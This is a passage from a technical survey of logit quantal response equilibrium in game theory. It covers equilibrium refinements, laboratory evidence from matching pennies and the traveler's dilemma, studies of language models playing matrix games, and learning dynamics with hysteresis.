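| Row plays B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column earns 1 from L and 0 from R whatever Row does, so Column plays L in every Nash equilibrium. Row's action T weakly dominates B, meaning T is never worse than B and is sometimes better. Against L, however, both actions earn Row 1, so Row can mix them in any proportion in equilibrium.

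Under softmax, Column plays R by mistake with probability ε = 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)). Row's advantage from T is ε, because T is better only when Column plays R. Row therefore plays T with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ε/τ)).

| Temperature τ | Column plays R | Row plays T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.567 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.559 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.5001 |

The ratio ε/τ is greatest at a temperature of about 0.78, where Row plays T 56.9 per cent of the time. At lower temperatures Row's sensitivity to payoffs grows, but Column's mistakes disappear faster. In the limit Row plays the weakly dominated action half the time.

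A larger penalty for playing B against R delays this but does not prevent it. If B's payoff against R is −99 instead of 0, Row plays T 96.6 per cent of the time at τ = 0.2. That falls to 51.1 per cent at τ = 0.1, and the limit is still an even split.

### Trembling-hand perfection

Selten proposed in 1975 that a reasonable equilibrium should survive a small chance of mistakes. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, state his condition in a form due to Roger Myerson. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of profiles in which every action has positive probability. In each profile, any action that is not a best response to the other players' strategies in that profile must have probability at most some bound, and this bound must shrink to zero along the sequence.

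In any such sequence for the game above, Column plays R with positive probability, so T is Row's only best response and the probability of B must go to zero. The only perfect equilibrium is therefore for Row to play T and Column to play L. The game has exactly one logit QRE at each temperature, and as the temperature goes to zero, Row's strategy approaches an even split between T and B, so the limit is not perfect.

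The two definitions differ in how much a player cares about rare mistakes. A player in Selten's definition reacts fully to any payoff difference, however small, while a softmax player reacts only to differences that are not small compared with τ.

Velez and Brown point out that McKelvey and Palfrey, who invented QRE, gave an example in 1995 in which the limit of logit QRE puts weight on weakly dominated actions. The two-by-two game above is a smaller example of the same effect.

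The logit limit can also exclude equilibria that are perfect. Velez and Brown discuss a symmetric game, adapted from one of Myerson's, in which the row player has the following payoffs, where c is a positive number.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | −7 − c |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Action 3 | −7 − c | −7 | −7 |

Both players choosing action 2 is a perfect equilibrium for every c. Let c be 100,000. Near this equilibrium, action 1 is better than action 2 only if the opponent plays action 1 more than 100,000 times as often as action 3. A logit opponent does this at low temperatures. Against someone playing action 2, the payoff from action 3 is 7 lower than the payoff from action 1, so the odds of a logit player choosing action 1 over action 3 are about exp(7/τ), which exceeds 100,000 once τ is below roughly 0.61. Action 1 is then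 better than action 2, so softmax players cannot stay near action 2, and this perfect equilibrium is not a logit limit. There are also logit limits that are not perfect equilibria.

### Games played in stages

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, adapt the theory to games with an order of moves. Agent quantal response equilibrium, or agent QRE, treats each player as a team of agents, one for every point at which the player might have to decide. Each agent makes a softmax response to the payoffs expected from that point on, given that play has reached it.

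Suppose that in the two-by-two game Column moves first, L ends the game, and Row chooses between T and B only after R. The payoff table is unchanged, but Row's agent now knows that Column has played R, so T is better by 1 instead of by ε. Row plays T with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/τ)), or 99.3 per cent at τ = 0.2, and always plays T in the limit. The earlier even split came from multiplying Row's payoff difference by the small probability that Column plays R, a factor that agent QRE leaves out.

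The logit version of agent QRE selects a single sequential equilibrium in generic games. A sequential equilibrium specifies beliefs as well as strategies. Each choice must be optimal given the player's beliefs at that point, even if play never reaches it, and the beliefs must be limits of those that follow from small mistakes as the mistakes vanish. Softmax players make such mistakes, so play reaches every point with positive probability and Bayes' rule determines the player's beliefs there.

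The drawback is that the answer depends on how one draws the game tree. Many theorists hold that two trees which give the players the same plans and payoffs describe the same game, a principle known as invariance. Agent QRE violates it, as Row's choice and the four paths to the stag both show. If each hunter first decides between Stag and Hare and then picks a path, the number of paths no longer affects the odds of the first decision, and the limit is mutual Hare instead of mutual Stag.

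The 1998 paper argues that people also violate invariance, meaning that they play differently in games that differ only in supposedly inessential ways. It reports that the predictions of agent QRE match some of the findings from experiments on such games by Schotter and colleagues.

Moving to the game tree does not resolve the problem of dominated actions in general. If Row and Column move simultaneously, agent QRE is the same as ordinary QRE, and Row still ends at an even split. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*, show a related difficulty with Selten's approach. An equilibrium that is perfect when trembles apply to each decision in the tree may still use a plan that is weakly dominated in the table of complete plans.

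### A signalling game and the intuitive criterion

In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other does not, and the other tries to infer it from the first player's actions. Suppose that an applicant is strong or weak with equal probability and knows which. She gets 0 if she doesn't apply. A weak applicant loses 1 by applying, whatever the employer decides. A strong applicant gains 1 if the employer accepts her and loses 4 if the employer rejects her. The employer, who sees only the application, gains 1 for accepting a strong applicant or rejecting a weak one, and 0 otherwise.

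In one equilibrium, strong applicants apply, weak ones do not, and the employer accepts everyone who applies. In another, nobody applies because the employer would assume that any applicant is probably weak and reject them.

The intuitive criterion tests equilibria of this second kind by checking who could gain from the unexpected action. Even if the employer accepted every applicant, only the strong would gain by applying. The employer should therefore conclude that any applicant is strong and accept her. Applying is then worthwhile for the strong, so the second equilibrium fails the test.

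The principal branch of agent QRE nevertheless leads to it.

| Temperature τ | Strong applies | Weak applies | Employer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.269 | 0.409 |
| 0.5 | 0.0011 | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| 0.2 | 0.000000002 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

At infinite temperature the employer accepts half of all applicants, so applying lowers a strong applicant's expected payoff by 1.5 and a weak applicant's by 1. As the temperature falls, the weak therefore apply by mistake more often than the strong. The employer responds by rejecting more applicants, which lowers the strong applicants' payoff from applying even further. The employer accepts more than half of applicants only if the strong apply more often than the weak, which happens only if the employer accepts more than 60 per cent. No logit QRE can therefore have an acceptance rate between 50 and 60 per cent. The branch starts at the bottom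 of that gap and moves down, so it cannot turn back and cross to higher acceptance rates.

The intuitive criterion depends on the highest payoff each type could get from applying, while softmax errors depend on what each type expects to lose at the employer's current acceptance rate. If a strong applicant lost 2 instead of 4 when rejected, strong applicants would apply more often from the start and the branch would lead to the first equilibrium. The limit switches between equilibria when this loss is 3, but the intuitive criterion gives the same result above and below 3.

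Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, ran laboratory experiments on games of this kind. They designed each signalling game so that two neighbouring refinements, such as sequential equilibrium and the intuitive criterion, would select different equilibria. Brandts and Holt ran other experiments. McKelvey and Palfrey re-examined both sets of data in 1998 and report that the equilibrium selected by logit agent QRE predicted behaviour, even where it conflicted with the intuitive criterion. This supports the idea that people infer who is likely to have made a mistake from how much that person would lose by making it. It is weaker support for the zero-temperature limit, since the subjects made errors at a positive rate.

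### A defect of the noise, or a sign of fragility

Whether an excluded equilibrium is implausible depends on how many kinds of noise exclude it. If the noise is unrestricted, no equilibrium is excluded. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008 that QRE can then reproduce any behaviour in any game, for instance by giving a bad action larger random bonuses than a good one. Goeree and colleagues reply that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed noise rules this out.

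Velez and Brown use a weaker restriction. They require only that if a player chooses one action more often than another, the action chosen more often has the higher expected payoff. They call Nash equilibria that are limits of such behaviour empirical equilibria, and prove that these are exactly the equilibria one can reach with regular response rules. Such rules give every action positive probability, vary continuously with payoffs, make an action more likely when its payoff rises, and make better actions more likely than worse ones.

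In games like that of Row and Column, the empirical equilibria are those in which Row plays T at least half the time. No regular rule, logit or otherwise, can therefore reach an equilibrium in which Row plays T only 30 per cent of the time. The logit limit is on the boundary of the set of empirical equilibria.

Other noise distributions lead to other points in that range. With independent Cauchy noise, which has much heavier tails, Column's errors shrink only in proportion to τ. Row's advantage from T divided by τ then approaches a positive constant, and in the limit Row plays T 59.8 per cent of the time. If the chance of a shock larger than x falls only as 1/√x, Column's errors shrink more slowly than τ, and in the limit Row always plays T. Whether the limit is perfect in this game therefore depends on the tails of the noise, about which theory gives little guidance.

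The exclusion of a 70 to 30 mix in the minority game is also less general than it looks. Such a mix requires commuter 1 to err more often than commuter 2, which is reasonable because her mistakes lower her payoff by 0.3 and his lower his by 0.7. The mix is therefore an empirical equilibrium, and some sequence of regular rules leads to it. Even logit noise can reach it if the commuters have different temperatures. When the other two have a temperature of 0.1, commuter 3 plays 70 to 30 at a temperature of 0.055. When their temperature falls to 0.05, commuter 3's must fall to 0.0029, and when theirs is 0.02, commuter 3's must be below one millionth. The equilibrium thus needs one player to become exponentially more precise than the others, which is a reason to doubt it when all three are similar people or copies of one program.

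The case against weakly dominated actions is weaker in practice than in theory. At τ = 0.1, splitting evenly lowers Row's payoff by about 0.00002 a play. Velez and Brown also review evidence that people keep choosing weakly dominated actions, both in experiments on mechanisms designed to make honest reporting a dominant strategy and in real school and career choices. A refinement that excludes all such actions would rule out this observed behaviour. However, the evidence does not favour an even split in particular, and people may choose a dominated action because they misunderstand the rules.

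An equilibrium can be a logit limit and still be unstable. Kets and Voorneveld also study the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. Uniform mixing by all three commuters is a logit QRE at every temperature, yet under this dynamic a small disturbance can move play away from it permanently. The equilibria with at most one mixing commuter are stable as a set, meaning that play disturbed slightly from the set returns to it. This set includes the 70 to 30 mix, which is not a logit limit.

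## Laboratory games: behaviour that stays far from the limit

When a game has only one Nash equilibrium, every sequence of logit QRE approaches it as the temperature falls to zero. Whether real players are anywhere near this limit remains an open question. The clearest tests come from games in which a player's equilibrium strategy does not depend on a payoff that would affect a noisy player's choices. Economists have run many experiments on two such games, asymmetric matching pennies and the traveler's dilemma.

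### Matching pennies with one larger prize

In matching pennies, Row wins if the two players' choices match and Column wins if they differ. In an experiment published in 1995, Jack Ochs tested a version in which one of Row's prizes is four times the other. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

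No pure equilibrium exists, because whoever loses would switch. Both players must therefore mix, and an exact maximizer mixes only between actions with equal expected payoffs. Row's expected payoffs are equal when Column plays Left one time in five, and Column's are equal when Row plays Top half the time. So each player's equilibrium mix depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's large prize rose from 4 to 400, Column would play Left far less often, but Row would still play Top half the time.

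Softmax players cannot behave like this at any positive temperature. Row would play Top at most half the time only if Column played Left at most one time in five. But Column plays Left that rarely only if Left pays less than Right, which requires Row to play Top more than half the time. Row therefore plays Top more than half the time in every logit QRE. Economists call this the own-payoff effect.

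Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, works through Ochs's data with the payoffs that McKelvey and Palfrey used when they first fitted QRE to them. In 1982 US cents, Row's prizes are worth 1.114 and 0.2785, and Column's are worth 1.114 each. Write p for the probability of Top and q for the probability of Left. A logit QRE then solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.3925q − 0.2785)/τ)) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.114(1 − 2p)/τ)).

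| Temperature τ (cents) | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.486 |
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.372 |
| 0.1 | 0.558 | 0.217 |
| limit | 0.500 | 0.200 |

As the temperature drops, Row's probability of playing Top rises and then falls. At first, the drop makes Row respond more strongly to the large prize. At lower temperatures, Column also responds more strongly and avoids Left, which makes Top less profitable.

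Ochs's subjects played the game repeatedly. For each block of plays, the table shows how often they chose each action, the precision λ = 1/τ that fits best, and the frequencies that this precision implies.

| Plays | Top, observed | Left, observed | Fitted λ | Top, fitted | Left, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
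| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

In the first three blocks, Row played Top more than half the time and Column played Left much more than a fifth of the time, as QRE predicts. QRE fits the third block almost exactly, but in the first it overstates how strongly Row responded to the large prize.

### Estimating the temperature

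Researchers usually estimate the precision by maximum likelihood. For each value of the precision, they compute the logit QRE on the principal branch and sum the log probabilities it assigns to the observed choices. The estimate is the precision with the largest sum. Turocy reproduces McKelvey and Palfrey's precision estimates with this method, but not the likelihoods they reported.

Computing an equilibrium for every candidate precision becomes slow in large games. In 2005, Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut that calculates each action's expected payoff from the observed frequencies of the other players' choices, then fits the softmax rule directly to those payoffs. For plays 17 to 32 of Ochs's game, the shortcut gives a precision of 1.52, close to the 1.57 from the usual method. For plays 1 to 16, it gives 1.01 instead of 1.85.

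On the last four plays, the usual method estimates infinite precision and the shortcut estimates zero. Given the observed frequencies, Top earned Row more than Bottom and Left earned Column more than Right, yet both players chose their worse action more often. Any positive precision would have them choose the better action more often, so the shortcut returns uniform play. The usual method can choose only points on the principal branch, where Row always plays Top more than half the time, so the closest it can get to the observed 45.5 per cent is the Nash limit. The infinite estimate therefore doesn't show that the subjects had become exact maximizers.

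It is hard to tell from this game whether the temperature falls with experience. The estimated precision dips and then doubles in the third block, which is consistent with learning, but the last block adds little because neither extreme describes it. Single estimates are also imprecise. Turocy simulated 100 experiments, each with 50 plays by players whose true precision was 1.5. Estimates from the usual method averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell outside 1.05 to 1.88. Estimates from the shortcut averaged 1.35.

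A temperature estimated in one game does not carry over well to another. With payoffs measured in 1982 cents, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated a precision of about 1.3 in a four-action game tested by Barry O'Neill, and about 0.25 in a five-action game tested by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. The estimate from Ochs's third block is thirteen times the one for the five-action game. Someone who used the temperature from one experiment to predict behaviour in another could be badly wrong about the amount of noise but still predict correctly which way a payoff change moves behaviour.

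### The traveler's dilemma

An airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks the owners to write down separately what the contents were worth. Each claim may be any whole number of cents from 80 to 200. Both owners receive the lower of the two claims, but if the claims differ, the airline also takes a penalty R from the owner who claimed more and gives it as a reward to the owner who claimed less.

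If both owners claim 200, either can switch to 199 and receive 199 + R, which is an improvement whenever R is more than one cent, the smallest step between claims. The same reasoning applies at every other claim above the minimum, so both claim 80 in the only Nash equilibrium, whether the penalty is 2 cents or 80 cents.

For a noisy player the size of the penalty matters. Raising a claim from x to x + 1 changes the expected payoff by

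P(other > x) − R × [P(other = x) + P(other = x + 1)].

Raising a claim from x to x + 1 earns an extra cent if the other owner has claimed more than x, but loses R if the other owner has claimed x or x + 1. Against an owner who is equally likely to make any of the 121 claims, the best claim is 190 or 191 when R is 5, 160 or 161 when R is 20, and 80 when R is 80. High-temperature players therefore start to move in very different directions depending on R, even though R has no effect on the equilibrium.

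Solving for the logit QRE at a temperature of 10 cents gives average claims that are similarly far apart.

| Penalty R (cents) | Nash claim | Average claim in logit QRE at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | about 181 |
| 20 | 80 | about 151 |
| 80 | 80 | between 82 and 83 |

With the largest penalty, about 95 per cent of claims are exactly 80, so a temperature of 10 is already close to the limit. With the smallest penalty, lowering the temperature from 10 to 1 raises the average claim slightly, to about 184. Less noisy players make fewer of the very low claims that reduce their payoffs, and they gain little by undercutting an opponent whose claims are spread over many high values. The average must still eventually fall to 80 as the temperature approaches zero, because limits of logit QRE are Nash equilibria.

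Monica Capra and colleagues reported experiments on this game in 1999, and Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt included it in a 2001 collection of games where small changes in payoffs make the standard predictions fail. In both studies, subjects claimed amounts near the minimum when the penalty was large and near the maximum when it was small. Logit QRE predicts this pattern with one temperature for all penalties. Other explanations are possible, such as people reasoning through only a few rounds of undercutting, but any successful explanation has to predict that subjects' claims depend on R.

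### Whether any data could refute QRE

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed that QRE with unrestricted noise can reproduce any behaviour, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions worth 1 and 2. The better action has no noise. The worse action receives a bonus of 2 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 18 otherwise, which averages to zero. The agent maximizes the noisy payoffs, so it chooses the worse action 90 per cent of the time. Changing these probabilities can produce any choice frequency.

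When noise is independent and identically distributed, swapping two actions' noise terms leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so actions with equal payoffs are equally likely and an action with a higher payoff is at least as likely as one with a lower payoff. Goeree and colleagues also point out that the objection applies to the logit and probit models economists use for individual decisions, where such noise is the normal assumption.

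Regular QRE instead restricts the response rule itself, using the same four axioms that define the regular rules behind empirical equilibria. Friedman and Mauersberger point out that two of them, positive probability and smoothness, are technical conditions that no data could contradict. The predictions come from the other two, which link higher payoffs to higher probabilities.

In Ochs's game, the axioms require Row to play Top more than half the time and Column to play Left between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. This region covers 15 per cent of the possible combinations of the two frequencies. The first three blocks of data fall inside it and the last falls outside. Data outside the region count against the theory, but four blocks are too few to reject it.

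Logit QRE with a shared temperature makes sharper predictions, and some of them fail. Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies pays Row 8 for Top against Left, 2 for Bottom against Right and 1 otherwise, up to a common factor, while Column gets 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. Solving for the logit QRE at different temperatures shows that Row never plays Top more than about 85 per cent of the time, but Goeree and Holt's subjects chose it 96 per cent of the time. The own-payoff effect was in the predicted direction, but it was too large for any shared temperature if players care only about expected money. Regular QRE allows 96 per cent, and so does a logit model in which Column is noisier than Row. Analysts can also estimate risk aversion along with the temperature, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey did for similar games in 2002. Each extra parameter improves the fit but leaves fewer outcomes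 that would count against the theory.

Friedman and Mauersberger try to limit this freedom by adding the symmetry condition they also applied to coordination games. In their examples, the condition excludes more than half of what regular QRE allows. When they reanalysed matching pennies experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) and by Selten and Chmura (2008), the stricter theory did nearly as well as regular QRE. Some of the remaining errors look as if one player is noisier than the other, and Friedman and Mauersberger suggest this may happen because some decisions are more complex than others.

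The reply to Haile and colleagues therefore rebuts the claim that QRE predicts nothing. It gives less support to the common practice of estimating a new temperature for each data set and reporting a good fit. A harder test is to use one temperature for several treatments, as in the table of penalties above.

### Language models in matrix games

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 individual decisions from six OpenAI GPT-5 deployments in the twelve games that Selten and Chmura had run with people. They fitted logit QRE separately to each game and pairing, and measured the error by the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the fitted ones. The average error was 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of language models. This means the fitted equilibrium gives a typical outcome about 1 per cent less probability than the observed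 frequencies do for people, and about 22 per cent less for the models. These errors were measured on the data used for fitting, so predictions for new data would probably be worse.

Zhao and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that lets players' choices be correlated and allows a separate margin of error for each action. It reduces the models' average error only to 0.235, so the assumption of independent choices accounts for little of the error.

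Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) play matching pennies. He set Row's large prize at three sizes, the largest of which gives the same payoff ratios as Goeree and Holt's game. When the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top more often as Row's prize rose. At the largest prize they chose it in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, close to the 96 per cent for human players and above the maximum of about 85 per cent that logit QRE allows with a shared temperature.

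The models resembled people only partly, because they hardly mixed at all. At the two larger prizes, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 versions of Row's prompt. At the smallest prize, where the two actions are symmetric, every model chose the action listed first in at least 96 per cent of replies. The average was still close to one half because Foster had listed each action first equally often. Anyone fitting a QRE to those averages would have mistaken the effect of listing order for random play.

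In the sample of reasoning he read, all the replies by Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and by Haiku as Column, calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then gave a reason for picking one action. Access to a random number generator brought Haiku and Luna close to equilibrium play. Gemma 4 drew a random number in only 7 per cent of its decisions at the larger prizes, and its play hardly changed.

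If the temperature is fixed in dollars, play should shift clearly towards Nash when every payoff rises tenfold. Foster raised the stakes from $10 to $100 and to $1,000, and no model's average share moved by more than 4.4 percentage points for a tenfold increase. The models were not paid, so this may show only that they treat the amounts as relative.

Some of these models play very close to the equilibrium when it is pure. In a game with three actions, Zhao and colleagues found three pairings of GPT-5 models that put 98 to 99 per cent of play on the only pure Nash equilibrium, and logit QRE at high precision can reproduce that. A player who almost always picks what seems the better action looks like an exact maximizer when the equilibrium is pure but is far from equilibrium when it is mixed. The poor fits in matching pennies are therefore weak evidence of a high temperature.

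Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, report precisions for four open-weight models across all 144 two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. The estimates, per point on a payoff scale from 1 to 4, are 2.04 for Qwen2.5-72B, 1.92 for its instruction-tuned version, 1.89 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.87 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 0.91 for people. They measure the response to an imagined opponent who plays both actions equally often, so they are not equilibrium estimates like those for Ochs's game.

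The precisions do not rank the models by skill either. GPT-OSS has the lowest precision, but it chose the action favoured by the game's equilibrium structure more reliably than the other three. That action was often not the better one against a random opponent, and choosing it in those cases lowered GPT-OSS's precision, which is defined by play against such an opponent. Ferraz and colleagues also had each model give its single most likely answer instead of a random sample, so the apparent noise comes from differences between games and between wordings of the same game.

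When they fitted an actual QRE to the same choices, six games had more than one solution at GPT-OSS's estimated precision. They kept the one their program found when started from uniform play, so even this descriptive exercise needed a rule for choosing among equilibria.

The measured precision can also depend on the software around a model. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier estimates from a bluffing game, which is a signalling game rather than a simple matrix game. Two reasoning models had often used up their token limit and returned nothing. The program recorded a fixed default move each time, so the published precisions for those models described the default. For the five models with usable answers, the corrected values run from 0.53 to 1.11, but they were calculated with a simplified payoff formula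 that differs from the game's real payoffs.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun then compared predictions on choices they had not used for fitting. A fixed bluffing rate for each model, which ignored payoffs, predicted these choices as well as or better than every version of QRE they tried. A fitted precision in that game is therefore not evidence that the models were responding to payoffs.

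## Learning in games while the temperature falls

A logit QRE describes play that has already settled. Players who start elsewhere have to adjust, and some ways of adjusting lead away from the equilibrium. So if the temperature falls while players learn, they may end up somewhere other than the limit of the equilibria.

### Losing stability

In matching pennies where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, even mixing is the only Nash equilibrium and the only logit QRE at every temperature τ. Under the logit-response dynamics, each player's mixed strategy is the softmax response to the other's mixed strategy in the previous round. If Column plays Heads with probability 1/2 + d, Heads earns Row 2d more than Tails. When d is small relative to τ, Row then plays Heads in the next round with probability of about 1/2 + d/(2τ). Column responds to Row's deviations by the same factor, 1/(2τ), in the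 opposite direction.

Small deviations therefore die out when τ is above 1/2 and grow when it is below 1/2. At τ = 0.3, the equilibrium is unchanged, but the players no longer approach it. They end up in a cycle of four rounds, in which each plays Heads with probability 0.95 for two rounds and 0.05 for the next two.

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, argues that players estimate payoffs more precisely as they gain experience, but only while other players' behaviour is stable. He therefore starts at infinite temperature, lowers it in small steps and lets the logit-response dynamics converge after each step. If the dynamics stop converging to a stable equilibrium, the temperature stops falling, at a point he calls a barrier to learning.

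One of his examples is a symmetric game in which the row player has the following payoffs, with θ below 1.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | θ |
| Action 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Among the first three actions, 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and 1 beats 3, as in rock, paper, scissors. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose action 4, which weakly dominates action 1. At low enough temperatures the game has a single logit QRE, in which both players nearly always choose action 4.

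Learners who cool down gradually may not get that far. Converted from precisions to temperatures, Compte's thresholds are as follows.

| θ | Dynamics lose stability below | Stable again below | Action 4 at the first threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | never | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 30% |

When θ is high, action 1 earns nearly as much as action 4, so noisy players still choose action 1 often. That makes action 2 attractive, which makes action 3 attractive, which brings players back to action 4. With θ = 0.7, this cycle stops the cooling at a temperature of 0.38, although the equilibrium is stable at temperatures below 0.14. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.49 removes this barrier without changing the pure equilibrium.

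Compte also finds barriers in the traveler's dilemma, where the dynamics are unstable at temperatures between about 2.4 and 6.7 for a penalty of 20, and between about 14 and 25 for a penalty of 80. With the larger penalty, the logit QRE at a temperature of 10 is stable and has nearly all claims at the minimum, but it lies beyond the barrier, so Compte's method predicts claims that are too high for large penalties. He notes that this barrier is thin and disappears if players sometimes make a claim close to the one they intended.

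The method needs no fitted temperature, and Ochs's version of matching pennies provides a test of it. With McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs, in cents, the dynamics lose stability at a temperature of about 0.41. At that temperature, Row plays Top 62 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 34 per cent. In the first three blocks of the experiment, subjects played Top 53 to 61 per cent of the time and Left 30 to 39 per cent. The match is good for a prediction with no free parameter, but one game is little evidence.

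A barrier also depends on how fast the players adjust. Suppose that in matching pennies with equal prizes each player moves only a fraction s of the way to the new softmax response in each round. Small deviations then die out whenever

s < 2 / (1 + 1/(4τ²)).

At τ = 0.1, players converge if they move 7 per cent of the way but not if they move 8 per cent. At τ = 0.05, the limit is about 2 per cent. Compte acknowledges that slower adjustment would let the temperature fall further, so his thresholds depend on how players learn as well as on the game.

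### Heating, cooling and hysteresis

In Q-learning for games without states, each player keeps an estimate of every action's payoff, moves the estimate a small step towards the payoff just observed, and chooses by softmax over the estimates. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, study the limit of very small steps, where learning follows differential equations whose rest points are exactly the logit QRE. They prove that with two players and two actions, play settles at a rest point at any positive temperature, including in matching pennies. They believe that earlier researchers who reported cycles had mistaken slow convergence for cycling.

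In a coordination game at low temperatures, learning has three rest points, one near each Nash equilibrium. The middle one is unstable, but the learners can settle at either of the other two. As the temperature rises, the middle point merges with one of the others and both disappear. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of equilibria.

In the stag hunt, where Stag pays 4 or nothing and Hare always pays 3, the equilibrium near mutual Stag disappears at a temperature of 0.279, where the upper curve turns back. Two hunters who start near mutual Stag at τ = 0.1 stay there as the temperature slowly rises to that point. Above it, they move to the only remaining equilibrium, near mutual Hare. If the temperature then returns to 0.1, they stay near Hare, because that equilibrium exists at every temperature along the way back. Because of this dependence on past temperatures, called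 hysteresis, each hunter now earns 3 instead of 4.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, find the same permanent loss in simulations of another stag hunt. Only one player needs to explore for this to happen. If one hunter chooses almost at random, the other does better with Hare and switches to it, and the first settles on Hare too once her temperature falls.

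They also prove that for any number M, there are games and starting points from which a period of exploration multiplies every player's eventual payoff by at least M, and others from which it divides every payoff by at least M. In one simulation with ten actions per player, learners from 100 starting points had settled at various local optima. After heating and cooling, they all reached the best outcome.

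When both players prefer the same equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, enough exploration leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium regardless of the schedule. Leonardos and Piliouras show that when the players prefer different equilibria, the outcome can depend on when and how strongly each of them explores.

An example from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) shows how much play and payoffs can change when only one player's temperature moves. Both players get nothing if they fail to match. Matching on action 1 gives Row 10 and Column 2, while matching on action 2 gives Row 5 and Column 4. With Row at a temperature of 1 and Column at 2, they start at an equilibrium where Row plays action 1 only 5 per cent of the time. Row's temperature then rises until only one equilibrium remains, and falls back to 1. Afterwards, Row plays action 1 about 99.7 per cent of the time. Calculated from these payoffs,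 Row's average payoff rises from about 4.2 to 7.3, while Column's falls from about 3.3 to 1.5.

Cooling and then warming can have a similar effect, even in a game with one Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan show that such games can have extra rest points when the players' temperatures differ, and that these points disappear when both temperatures are low enough. The following payoffs have the same ratios as one of their examples.

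| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 1.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row plays Bottom | 0, −0.8 | 0, 0 |

Top is always better for Row, and Column prefers Left only if Row plays Top more than 80 per cent of the time. Let Column's temperature be 0.02 and Row's 0.5. At one stable rest point, Row plays Top 55 per cent of the time and Column almost always plays Right. If Row's temperature falls to 0.05, Row plays Top 88 per cent of the time even against Right, so Column switches to Left, which makes Top better still for Row. After Row's temperature returns to 0.5, Row plays Top 90 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 99 per cent of the time, even though both temperatures are the same as at the start.

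A learner's temperature can also come from how fast it forgets. *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013) studies players who add up past payoffs, discount older ones by a factor λ per unit of time, and apply a smooth choice rule to the totals. With the logit rule and constant payoffs u(a), the totals settle at u(a)/log(1/λ), so the players behave like softmax players with temperature log(1/λ). A factor of 0.9 gives a temperature of about 0.105, and 0.99 gives about 0.01. Forgetting more slowly lowers a player's temperature, but the player then takes longer to notice that the others have changed their play.

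### Waiting times and the order of limits

The differential equations above use average payoffs, so hunters near mutual Stag at a constant low temperature never leave it. Real players respond to particular actions, and an unlucky sequence of mistakes can move them from one equilibrium to another. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, introduced a process, now known as logit dynamics, that allows for this. Unlike in the logit-response dynamics, one randomly chosen player revises at a time and makes a softmax response to the others' current actions.

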